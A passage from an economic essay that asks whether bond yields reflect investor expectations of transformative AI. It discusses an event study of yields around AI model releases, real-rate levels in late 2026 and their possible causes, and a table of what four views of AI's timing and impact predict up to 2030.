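*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines how bond yields moved around 30 release dates of major AI models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Under the Ramsey rule, yields should rise if good news about AI makes investors expect faster growth. Instead they fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks.

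Many other things move bond yields, so the two economists checked whether the fall could be chance. They replaced the real release dates with random ones 5,000 times, keeping the number in each year the same, and measured yields around those dates. In a window of 15 trading days before and after each release, such a large fall was rare enough to be statistically significant, even after they corrected for testing many bonds. In a window of 30 days it was not, so the result is suggestive but depends on the length of the window.

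They also sorted the releases by whether the forecasting site Metaculus's date for general AI moved earlier or later around the time of each release. Yields fell by a statistically significant amount only around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. This is some evidence that investors were reacting to AI progress and not to something else that happened at the same time.

Andrews and Farboodi offer several explanations. In a simple model, the average AI release would have lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. It seems odd that better AI would make investors expect less growth or a lower chance of abundance. Maresca's explanation is more natural, because it could make ordinary savers more anxious about their incomes. AI might also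 raise the incomes of rich people who save most of what they earn, or improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer.

We can't tell from the data which of these explanations is right. But if better AI pushes yields down, Chow and his co-authors' method could give the wrong answer even about the date, because investors who came to expect AI sooner might accept lower rates.

### Real rates at the end of 2026

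Real rates have risen sharply since 2022. On 23 November 2026 they were 2.58 percent for five years, 2.78 percent for ten and 3.19 percent for thirty, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a report on the German site aktiencheck.de. Four days earlier, the US Treasury sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.903 percent, the highest at a ten-year auction since July 2002, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026). In August, thirty-year inflation-linked bonds sold at a real yield of 2.973 percent, the highest since 2001, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026).

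The thirty-year rate is therefore about 1.6 points higher than at the end of 2022. If AI were the only cause, this rise would correspond to roughly a 25 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043 in the model from that time, but other causes are clearly involved. American prices rose by 3.8 percent in the year to October, and traders were almost certain that the Federal Reserve would raise its interest rate in December. Tipswatch attributes most of the rise in real yields during 2026 to an inflation shock.

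*Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the rise in ten-year yields since late February was in the real rate. Inflation alone doesn't have to raise real yields, because investors could ask for higher nominal rates to make up for it. Tighter central bank policy would explain part of the rise in real yields, and heavy borrowing would explain more. A Reuters columnist argues that AI is an important cause, citing a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion in AI investment over five years. Companies that need so much money compete with other borrowers and push rates up.

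That kind of rise can happen whether or not the investment succeeds. Companies borrowed heavily for data centres because they expected AI to be valuable, and interest rates would be just as high today if that expectation were wrong. High rates caused by construction therefore reflect what managers and lenders believe, and those rates would probably fall again if the spending stopped.

The latest rise in real yields is weak evidence of a link with AI. METR published its report on faster progress at Anthropic on 5 November, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) shows the ten-year real yield rising from 2.63 percent on 6 November to 2.92 percent on 16 November. This is one event in a turbulent month for bonds, though, and yields usually fell after the AI releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied.

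Interest rates differ little between maturities. They imply a rate of about 3.4 percent for the period from ten to thirty years ahead, compared with 2.6 percent for the next five years. Lenders normally want a higher rate for tying up their money for longer, so even this gap needn't mean that they expect faster growth. Under the Ramsey rule, investors who were confident of 30 percent growth from the 2040s would demand a far higher rate. Current rates are compatible with investors seeing either a modest chance of such growth or none.

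### What each view predicts

The table shows what the four views imply for the American economy up to about 2030. The growth thresholds are rough. The table omits interest rates because, after the findings on AI releases, it is unclear even whether rates should rise or fall.

Someone who expects AI's effects to come later but be larger predicts much the same next few years as someone who thinks they will always be modest. Their predictions should differ sooner for single industries. If AI took over the last human tasks in one industry, the person expecting large effects would predict a jump in output or a collapse in prices, while the person expecting modest effects would predict that regulation, customers or a new bottleneck would keep the change small. Such a jump or collapse would be useful evidence about bottlenecks, although one industry can change completely without much effect on the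 whole economy.

| View | What it predicts up to about 2030 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Soon and large | AI can do nearly all office work, and growth passes 5 percent a year | In the early 2030s AI still can't do most office jobs, or it can and growth stays near 2 percent |
| Soon and small | AI can do nearly all office work, but growth stays below about 3 percent | Growth above 5 percent for several years that isn't a recovery from a recession |
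| Later but larger | AI improves but still needs people for many tasks, and growth stays near 2 or 3 percent | Growth passes 5 percent before the early 2030s, or AI does nearly all work for years without speeding up growth |
| Later and small | Firms adopt AI slowly, people spend more time supervising it, and growth stays near 2 percent | AI spreads quickly through cautious fields such as medicine, or growth passes 5 percent for several years at any date |
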